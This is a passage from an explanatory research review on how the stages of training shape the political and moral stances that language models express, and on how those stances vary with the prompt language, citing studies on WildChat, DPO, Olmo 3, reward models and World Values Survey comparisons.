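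The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote on value-laden subjects. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as plain questions, filtered out the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each saved copy of a model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. Two researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

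Two numbers describe each change. The drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and the end of a training stage. The drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point in the stage.

Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 base models with 4 and 8 billion, each on one of two public SFT datasets. They used about 256,000 examples from the English part of WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. They also used about 47,000 instructions with answers from Alpaca, most of which an OpenAI model had generated.

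SFT changed the stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or 9% of the training steps. Bhatia and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 500 steps out of roughly 6,000, so this is about the first copy they could test, and the change may have been faster. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the same model's probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

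The different stances in the two datasets explain most of this. Among WildChat conversations on the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions, which implies that about 45% of all WildChat conversations on these topics were refusals. Llama was therefore learning ChatGPT's reluctance to take sides, although the people who compiled WildChat did not intend to teach this.

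Part of any early change could come from the model learning to answer questions. The prompt for the base models was only a question followed by "Response:", and a base model that goes off topic may get a neutral label. But both datasets teach a model to answer questions, and they moved Llama's stances in different directions, so learning to answer can't be the whole explanation.

### Preference data with and without a contrast

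Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen reference copy and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. They call the resulting changes minimal and argue that this is because the two answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style.

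Standard preference data changed values less than WildChat had, but the amount depended on the topic and the method, and some of the changes were too large to call "minimal". Training on UltraFeedback with SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for climate action by 0.27, and training with PPO raised them by 0.11 and 0.20. By comparison, SFT on Alpaca had raised Llama's support for immigration by only 0.15.

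To test their explanation, they built a dataset from 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, a Qwen model wrote one answer that supports a value and one that opposes it. One version of the dataset marked the supportive answers as better, and the other marked the opposing answers as better. The table shows how much the rewarded stance rose in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
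|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Preference optimization can change a model's values when the data favors different ones. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO moves a model only partway when the data contradicts what the model learned in SFT. The abortion result doesn't fit that claim, because a rise of 0.90 means that a mostly neutral model ended up opposed in at least 90% of its answers.

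They attribute the differences between the columns to the methods themselves. PPO, for example, penalizes moving away from the SFT model. However, they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could account for much of its lead. PPO also wasn't always weak, since it raised opposition in another of their models by 0.35 on abortion and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. PPO learns from answers the model writes during training, so it can only reward stances the model already sometimes takes. The Llama model in the table was neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time, while the other model already opposed it in at least 17% of its answers.

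Real preference data can also change a model's values if researchers pick the right pairs. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer clearly fits a given value better. They collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Training Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models on one value at a time consistently moved them towards that value. The standard datasets evidently contain thousands of pairs whose answers differ clearly on a value, even if most of their pairs do not.

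Training on one value also shifted others, so a dataset can change values that its text never mentions. Similar wording in the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity for the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45.

### Olmo 3 and the effect of refusals

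*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reached a different conclusion about preference optimization. It measured the values of Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model, after each stage of training. Each test question makes the model weigh two values against each other, and the combined results rank 265 values. SFT moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

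Sun and colleagues could also predict the changes during DPO without training anything. For each value $v$ they found a direction $u_v$ in the model's internal activity, then measured how far the preference data points along it:

$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{w}-a_i^{l}\right)\cdot u_v$$

Here $a_i^{w}$ is the model's activity on the preferred answer in pair $i$, $a_i^{l}$ is its activity on the rejected answer, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A value with a higher score should gain more from training. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

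This strong result may reflect only one underlying change. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in expressed values during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often. On many of the test questions, refusing is the fullest way to express a value such as protecting children, so a model that refuses less will express many values less at the same time. They suspect that their method mainly detected this tendency.

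*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with a different method. The researchers searched Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Models trained on Dolci were worse than the SFT model at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

Differences in the data explain part of the disagreement with Bhatia and colleagues. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answer in many pairs comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs rewards whatever separates a large model from a small one, which may include how readily each complies with a risky request. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the two answers in a pair usually take much the same position.

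The measurements differ even more. Bhatia and colleagues count both a refusal to discuss immigration and a balanced discussion of it as neutral. If DPO taught a model to replace refusals with balanced discussions, their test would show no change, but the ranking of 265 values could change a great deal. Conversely, a model could become far more supportive of immigration while refusing just as often. The two studies could both be right if preference optimization changes Olmo's willingness to answer more than its political stances. Running both tests on the same saved copies would settle this.

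In a further experiment, DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, even though the preferred answers in that data are safer than the rejected ones. The preferred answers were still much less safe than those Olmo was already writing, so the outcome depends on how they compare with the model's own answers as well as with the rejected ones.

Studies agree that SFT is important. Google DeepMind researchers found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini come from pretraining combined with SFT rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

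### Pretraining differences that survive

Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining. The most direct test of its influence is to change the pretraining data and keep all later training the same, which few researchers can afford. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI, this base model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text.

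Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. Afterwards, when the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the bad action 9% and 34% of the time. The difference in log-odds was 2.1 before post-training and 1.7 after, though the prompts differed. Post-training weakened the effect of the pretraining data but left most of it in place.

Post-training sometimes changed how the models ranked. A third model, trained on extra documents that showed AI systems behaving badly, chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51%) but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. These questions concern the conduct of AI systems, and post-training may change attitudes to divorce or religion more or less easily.

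Pretraining can also influence a chat model indirectly, through the reward model, which developers normally build from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what reward models keep from the language models they are built on. They took ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

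They then compared two groups of words from a psychological dictionary. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Among the ten best-scoring tokens for the greatest thing, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preferences. The Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

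The same split appeared in the word probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma chat model and of the pretrained models behind them. To compare whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues gave each token a score:

$$\text{score}(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token $y$ and $q$ is Llama's. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the list, and the second is positive when Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does. If Llama gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.6 and Gemma gave it 0.2, the score would be 0.44. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love".

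Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma chat models, with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs, more than the 61,000 that Bhatia and colleagues took from UltraFeedback. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

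These results cover only one-word answers and two kinds of words. They don't show that a chat model would pick up the same leaning, since Starling's preferences between countries stayed close to those of its base model, not its reward model. But they do show that a reward model isn't a neutral record of what its raters preferred. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence of the base model's influence, using a psychological model of polite speech to track how chat models balance competing aims during reinforcement learning. The models' values shifted most in the early steps, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more lasting influence than the choice of feedback data or training method.

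### What a model represents and what it says

A model's answers show only part of what it has learned. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Like Xu and colleagues, they found a direction in each model's internal activity for each concept. They did this by comparing about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation with control scenarios that only break a social convention.

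Yu and colleagues then tested whether these directions also identify Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation. The directions did so in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, so the models had learned to distinguish these concerns before any post-training. Some of the distinctions were faint, with separations ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Each figure comes from the model layer that gave the clearest result.

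Post-training sharpened the distinction for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but it blurred the distinctions for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, no distinction changed by more than 0.14.

A direction for authority shows that a model can recognize when a text is about authority, but not whether the model will side with authority. To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' internal activity while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding the direction more strongly produced a steadily larger change in the answers.

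How much the answers changed depended on post-training. A push of the same relative size had over three times as much effect on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as on its base model. In the Qwen families, it had only a quarter to half as much effect on the chat versions as on the base models.

A single question about political views, on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, most clearly separates what a model represents from what it says. When Yu and colleagues pushed the models away from authority and towards care, all three Qwen2.5 base models described themselves as more liberal, but the answers of their chat versions didn't change. Yu and colleagues think post-training suppresses statements about a model's own politics. In the two smaller chat models, the same push still slightly changed most of the answers about other values, so these models still represented the distinction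 between authority and care, and it had some effect on their answers.

A chat model might give the same answer about its politics in every language but still treat care and authority differently when giving advice in Chinese than in English.

### Inferences for other languages

None of these experiments compared languages, and Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how their directions would carry over to other languages. What follows is inference from how each stage works.

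SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers in its data, so it moves answers that start out different towards the same stance. If English SFT carried over equally well to Swedish and Indonesian, answers in both languages would move the same fraction of the way to the stance in the English data, and the gap between them would shrink.

Preference optimization should behave differently. Bhalla and colleagues restate a known result about its ideal outcome, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

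$$p_{\text{new}}(y|x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ again controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Dividing the probabilities of two answers, $a$ and $b$, and taking the logarithm gives:

$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{new}}=\text{log-odds}_{\text{old}}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

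If the reward is the same for both stances, the log-odds don't change. This is the limiting case of the finding about standard preference data. If the reward favors one stance by the same amount in every language, the log-odds shift equally in all of them.

The table applies both rules to the invented base model introduced at the start, which had log-odds of 0 in Swedish and −1.4 in Indonesian for the answer that divorce is justifiable. The SFT data has log-odds of 2 for that answer, and the reward is large enough to add 1 to the model's log-odds in Swedish.

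| Training | Swedish | Indonesian | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| SFT moves both languages halfway to the target | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SFT moves Swedish 90% of the way and Indonesian 20% | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.5 |
| Preference optimization, equal reward difference | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Preference optimization, half the reward difference in Indonesian | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.9 |

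Real training falls well short of these ideals, but the table shows why it matters which stage sets most of a model's values. If it is SFT, as Bhatia and colleagues found, English post-training should reduce differences between languages where it carries over well and widen them where it doesn't, as may have happened between English and Chinese in the models that judged international disputes. Translating the 550 questions and testing copies of a model saved early in SFT would show whether answers in different languages converge while the English answers are changing fastest.

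If training on WildChat makes a model's answers more alike across languages, the most likely reason is that the model declines to take sides in every language, without adopting anyone's view of immigration. The Olmo results suggest a less obvious pattern, in which the gap between languages grows during SFT and shrinks during DPO. If refusals learned from English data carry over only weakly to Indonesian, SFT would make the model more cautious in Swedish than in Indonesian, and DPO would then remove more of that caution in Swedish. Comparing only the base and final models could miss both changes.

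Reward models could preserve differences that began in pretraining. If a base model links marriage with duty in Indonesian and with personal choice in Swedish, a reward model built from it may score answers accordingly, even after training on English preferences alone. The reward difference would then vary by language, so the shift would no longer be uniform. But some leanings may be shared across a model's languages. In the comparison of Llama and Gemma, a Chinese word for love was among the tokens that leaned furthest towards Gemma, even though the question about the greatest thing was in English. The word's score was tiny, however.

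The changes within the matched pairs are selective, so a single rule is unlikely to hold for all models. If a model represents care in nearly the same way in English and French, the sharpening in Llama 3.1 8B and the blurring in Qwen2.5 7B should each appear in both languages. Either change could be weaker in a language whose directions differ more from the English ones, such as Swahili, which would leave the moral distinctions in that language closer to those of the base model.

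## Language differences that remain in finished chat models

Most people use only finished chat models. Whatever each stage of training contributed, the values these models express may still depend on the prompt language, and the differences may not match the views of the people who speak each language. For example, a model could approve of divorce more in Indonesian than in Swedish, even though Swedes approve of it more than Indonesians do.

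The studies in this section tested chat models but no base models, so they can't show whether post-training created a language gap, reduced it or left it unchanged.

### American and local values in Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Rystrøm and colleagues designed their Danish and Dutch tests to show whether local or American opinion influences a model's answers more. Their preprint covers six chat models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They call a model US-centred in a language if its answers match American survey results better than survey results from the countries where the language is native.

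| Prompt language | Countries compared with the United States | US-centred models |
|---|---|---|
| English | Other English-speaking countries | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | Denmark | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | Portugal and Brazil | 0 of 6 |

This doesn't settle whether pretraining or English post-training has more influence, since Dutch leaned clearly American but Danish was split.

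The American lean also varied between models with similar post-training. Google tuned all three Gemma models mainly on English instructions, yet the larger ones were significantly less US-centred in Dutch. Size may not be the only reason, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a more capable one and trained the largest in the ordinary way. In Danish, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Gemma leaned American, but later models generally did so less.

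The lack of an American lead in Portuguese doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches Brazil or Portugal well. The best match in the study was a correlation of only about 0.4, and most of the countries resemble each other much more closely than that.

Much of the mismatch may be noise. Rystrøm and colleagues measured each model's self-consistency by asking about the same topics repeatedly, with varied prompts, and correlating the results. Resampled human surveys scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models scored lower, particularly outside English. In the preprint, self-consistency predicted cultural alignment better than language skill did. A rise of 0.1 in self-consistency was associated with a rise of about 0.06 in alignment. The effect of language skill depended on the developer. It was positive in all four languages for Gemma, but for OpenAI's models it was significantly positive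 only in English and significantly negative in Dutch.

Part of the self-consistency result follows from arithmetic, because random variation weakens any correlation. A standard approximation is:

$$r_{\text{measured}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{c_{\text{model}}\,c_{\text{survey}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that noise-free answers would have with the survey, and each $c$ is a self-consistency score. If two models both have a true correlation of 0.7 and the survey's consistency is 0.75, the model with a self-consistency of 0.3 would have a measured correlation of 0.33, and the one with a self-consistency of 0.7 would have 0.51. Noise also shrinks the difference between a model's match with Americans and its match with Danes, so it is more likely to hide a closer match with Americans than to create one. This may help explain why all six models were US-centred in English,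 where their answers were most consistent.

In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added the OLMo 2 models and treated self-consistency mainly as something to control for. They also found that a model's answers agreed less between languages than within one language, so changing the language had an effect beyond ordinary noise, even though it didn't bring the answers close to local opinion. Opinion differs sharply between the countries on some topics, such as abortion, which about 8% of Danes and close to 40% of Americans oppose.

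### Prompting in a language or naming a culture

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared prompts that name a country with prompts that leave it unstated. They tested ten chat models on 39 WVS questions and 24 from Hofstede's survey. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Turkish with Turkey and Persian with Iran, and native speakers checked the translated prompts.

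The comparison uses three kinds of prompt. The first asks in Turkish for the answer of "a human", so only the language points to Turkey. The second asks in Turkish for a Turkish person's answer, and the third asks in English for a Turkish person's answer. Each model answered every version of every question 12 times.

The researchers also tried plain questions, without the instruction to answer as a human, but dropped the results because models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need any. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the preprint of the study, notes that most earlier studies used plain questions. Even when told to answer as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable reply only 36% of the time in Persian, compared with 92% in Japanese.

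The prompt language changed the answers about as much as naming a culture did. The preprint measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation between countries divided by the mean. The table shows this coefficient for people and for two kinds of prompt, with the prompt figures averaged over the ten models.

| WVS question | People | Local language, no country named | English, country named |
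|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is divorce justifiable? | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Is suicide justifiable? | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Is it important to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Average of all 39 questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On average, the models' answers varied nearly as much between languages as people's answers do between countries, but this average obscures large differences between topics. The models' answers varied far less than people's on homosexuality and abortion, where people disagree strongly, and nearly twice as much as people's on the importance of science.

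The coefficient of variation exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it falls as the mean rises if the standard deviation stays the same, and the models gave homosexuality high ratings in most settings. For example, a standard deviation of 2 gives a coefficient of 0.5 when the mean is 4 and 0.25 when the mean is 8. But even if the models' mean was twice the human one, that would only halve the coefficient, and the models' coefficient was about a sixth of the human one.

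Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' answers with human results across the countries to see whether the answers varied in the same direction as people's. These are the average correlations for four of Hofstede's six dimensions.

| Dimension | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
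| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Drive for achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

With the prompt language alone, the correlation with the human results averaged only 0.10 across all six dimensions. Models differed widely: on individualism, GPT-4o's answers to prompts in Chinese, Turkish and other local languages had a correlation of 0.79 with the human results, while Mistral's had −0.31. With at most 11 countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so many of these could be due to chance.

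The better results for English prompts suggest that the models had learned much about national differences but didn't express it when the prompt's language was the only clue to the country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had expected the combination of local language and named culture to work best, but overall it did no better than naming the culture in English. Perhaps the models associate facts about Turkey more strongly with the English word "Turkish" than with the Turkish language. Some of these associations are stereotypes. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini wrote about leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

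The models kept a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on social tolerance, and models from American, European and Chinese developers behaved alike. In the human data, the values of these four countries cluster together. An answer that matches American values will therefore often match Dutch values too, so the bias towards American values that Rystrøm and colleagues found in Dutch may reflect fairly small differences.

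Official survey translations can themselves create differences. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives the example of the WVS question about casual sex, which asks in German about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships and in Arabic about sex outside marriage. A model's German answers can still be fairly compared with those of Germans, who responded to the same wording, but not with its own Arabic answers, because the gap would partly reflect the difference between the questions.

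### Evidence that the local language helps

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports a more favourable result. The researchers chose ten countries, with eight languages between them, that the WVS had each surveyed in a single language. They asked eight chat models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, and compared the estimates with the survey using the Wasserstein-based agreement score. Prompting in the local language improved the match with the country's survey answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

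The table gives the average scores for the two countries that the paper shows in detail.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Switching the language helped almost exactly as much as naming the country, and the two effects added up, contrary to what Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found. The gains are consistent but modest. DeepSeek-R1's scores with English prompts ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States, so a gain of about 0.02 closes only about a fifth of that gap. Newer models didn't always benefit. GPT-5's match with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 with Chinese prompts, but its match with Germany fell very slightly with German prompts.

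The different tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A model that estimates percentages can represent people who disagree, while one that gives a single rating has to pick one position. The prompts also included five worked examples of the answer format. The agreement score, unlike a correlation across countries, doesn't show whether a model distinguishes between the countries. It could rise for several countries at once if prompts in other languages made the estimates more evenly spread.

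Checking whether Chinese prompts improve the match with China more than the match with Germany would help settle this. The comparison matters because, in the mT5 experiment, Bible training brought the German answers closer to Germany's survey results but even closer to Serbia's.

### Moral differences between countries

*Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) covers the largest set of languages. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions about what is justifiable, in the languages of the WVS and the closely related European Values Study, and averaged ten answers per question in each language. To score each country, they weighted the languages by their share of the questionnaires there. Switzerland's score, for example, is 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

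The answers clearly differed by language, and even answers in related languages weren't consistently similar. The answers matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

Vicario and colleagues then asked whether the model preserved the moral distances between countries. They measured the distance between two countries as the root mean square of their differences across the questions. Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

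The pattern depended on the topic:

- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in all languages stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries. This accounts for most of the lost distance.
- On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, more strictly than people do.
- On suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, the model was more permissive than people outside the WEIRD countries, with no consistent direction within them.
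- On political violence, people in nearly all countries reject it, but the model's answers varied widely by language and were often near the middle of the scale.

Vicario and colleagues describe the model's answers on abortion and similar topics as more restrictive than local opinion outside the WEIRD countries. This is probably a mistake, since people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of such practices. Answers close to theirs should be more permissive than local opinion elsewhere.

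The model's answers about political violence differed between languages whose speakers largely agree on it, so a gap between languages does not always reflect cultural knowledge. The researchers suggest that the answers depended on how each language's wording led the model to interpret "political violence". The questions on science in the other study also showed that the prompt language can add variation that does not exist among people.

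Some of the convergence between countries comes from the study's design. The model gives one set of answers in Spanish, so Argentina, Chile and Mexico get identical scores even if their people hold different values. Answers in English also make up 86% of Kenya's score and 55% of Nigeria's, which pulls these two non-WEIRD countries towards Australia and Britain regardless of the values the model expresses. Repeating the analysis with one country per language would show how much of the convergence remains.

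The evidence for convergence also comes from one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. But the ten models that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested also gave similar answers across languages on homosexuality and abortion, so the pattern isn't unique to GPT-4o mini. English post-training could have caused it, especially as developers might want an assistant to give the same answer on these topics everywhere. But the base models may already have answered alike in every language.

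### Moral verdicts and moral reasoning in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested the decisions models make in moral dilemmas, rather than the general attitudes that surveys measure. They gave 13 chat models with 2 to 70 billion parameters dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models reasoned step by step and judged whether an action was permissible. The researchers translated three of the four test sets, two from English and one from Chinese, into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has separate human judgments from speakers of each language.

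UniMoral gives the most direct test of whether a model's verdicts match those of local people. The average F1 scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. English scored highest even though the models' answers in each language were compared with those of its own speakers. On the dilemmas of Chinese origin, Russian scored highest, at 0.51, with English, Spanish and Chinese close behind.

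These scores depend on both the models' values and their skill, and the Hindi score is so low that the models may have given the same verdict every time. A model that did this would score 0.33 if people had found half the actions permissible. Counting how often the models gave each verdict in Hindi would show whether this happened.

The reasoning differed less across languages than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the explanations of Qwen-3.5-27B, the best of the 13 models, by ethical theory. Weighing consequences was the most common type of reasoning in five languages, with a share of 38% to 56%, while duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi, with 38%. The Chinese explanations did not clearly emphasize harmony or the collective, although research on Chinese ethics might suggest that they would.

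Some similarity in reasoning is expected, because each translation of a dilemma contains the same people and possible harms. The evidence is also narrow, as it comes from one model's explanations and another model's labels. An expert checked 40 of those labels, in English and Hindi only, and the average error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English. The Hindi exception is therefore less certain than the broad similarity among the other five languages.

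Farid and colleagues then looked for links between the models' decisions and local values, using a moral foundations questionnaire that UniMoral's human judges had filled in. Care didn't predict the models' decisions in any of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness was linked negatively to the decisions in English and positively in Spanish, which is hard to explain as a cultural difference. A dilemma's text may reveal little about the values of the people who judged it, so weak links are not surprising. Still, these results give no evidence that the models applied local values when the language changed.

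The same paper offers limited evidence about training stages. The researchers matched OLMo-2-32B's English answers to training documents, of which 96.4% came from the main pretraining stage and 2.8% from post-training. For Russian answers, a much larger share came from later stages. These shares don't measure each stage's influence, because pretraining data is so much larger that most phrases will turn up there. Farid and colleagues add that post-training examples resemble a model's explanations in form, so matches with them may reflect an answer's style rather than the source of its moral view. The matched passages also covered only about 3% of the words in English answers.

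### The United States and China in English, Mandarin and Portuguese

Language had its most uniform effect on contested political topics. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* tested five Chinese chat models, five American ones and one from Mistral on statements about seven topics, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade. In the current version of the study, the models choose between four levels of agreement and disagreement. Scores run from −2 (fully on China's side) to +2 (fully on America's).

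Each statement also appears in reverse. For example, one statement is that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its counterpart is the opposite. A model that agrees with both gets an overall score of zero, which keeps differences in how readily chat models agree from skewing the results. Mistral's model agreed with more statements than any other, yet its score was 0.05, which is almost neutral. Qwen's answers depended on the framing just as much, but its score was −0.73, so it did lean towards China.

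All eleven models moved towards China when prompted in Mandarin instead of English. The shifts averaged 0.84 points, with a margin of error of about 0.22, and ranged from 0.49 to 1.32. If each direction were equally likely, all eleven models would move the same way about one time in a thousand.

A shift like this could come from using any language other than English, rather than from the views found in Mandarin training text. The wording is translated, and the model may be less skilled or less cautious in the new language. The researchers therefore repeated the test in Portuguese, whose speakers belong to neither side. The average shift towards China was only 0.12, and it appeared in eight of the eleven models. This rules out leaving English as the cause of most of the Mandarin effect, though a small general effect remains.

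The comparison with Portuguese doesn't show that Chinese text is the cause. Portuguese is closely related to other large Western European languages and shares an alphabet with English, so English post-training may carry over to it much better than to Mandarin. In the matched pairs that judged disputes between countries, post-training moved the Western models away from China in English but hardly at all in Chinese. If something similar happened here, the Mandarin answers would look pro-Chinese partly because English training had moved the English and Portuguese answers away from China. Hindi or Japanese would be a stronger control, because both are distant from English and neither has an obvious reason to favour China. The researchers describe the link to Chinese text as an association, since they didn't change any training data.

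Switching from English to Mandarin changed the slant about as much as switching from an American model to a Chinese one, and the two effects were nearly independent. The Chinese models averaged −0.75 across both languages, and the American models averaged +0.12. If the average language shift applied equally to both groups, an American model in Mandarin and a Chinese model in English would both score about −0.3.

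The study scores refusals as neutral, which could have distorted the result. ByteDance's model took no side in 58% of its replies, most often on the Belt and Road Initiative and the South China Sea. The effects kept the same direction when the researchers excluded such replies.

The uniform shift conflicts with the result of the test of disputes, in which Chinese prompts made Qwen and Baichuan less favourable to China. The models here were different and much newer, and the statements cover subjects that test did not cover, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang.

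The study includes no surveys, so it can't show whether the Mandarin answers match what Mandarin speakers think. A shift towards China's side would be expected if the answers matched mainland opinion, but also if the models had absorbed state media, which influences how much text takes each position without necessarily reflecting private opinion. Mandarin is also the main language of Taiwan, so a single Mandarin answer about whether an American promise to defend the island would keep the peace is unlikely to represent people in both Beijing and Taipei.

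## Training meant to keep or restore cultural differences

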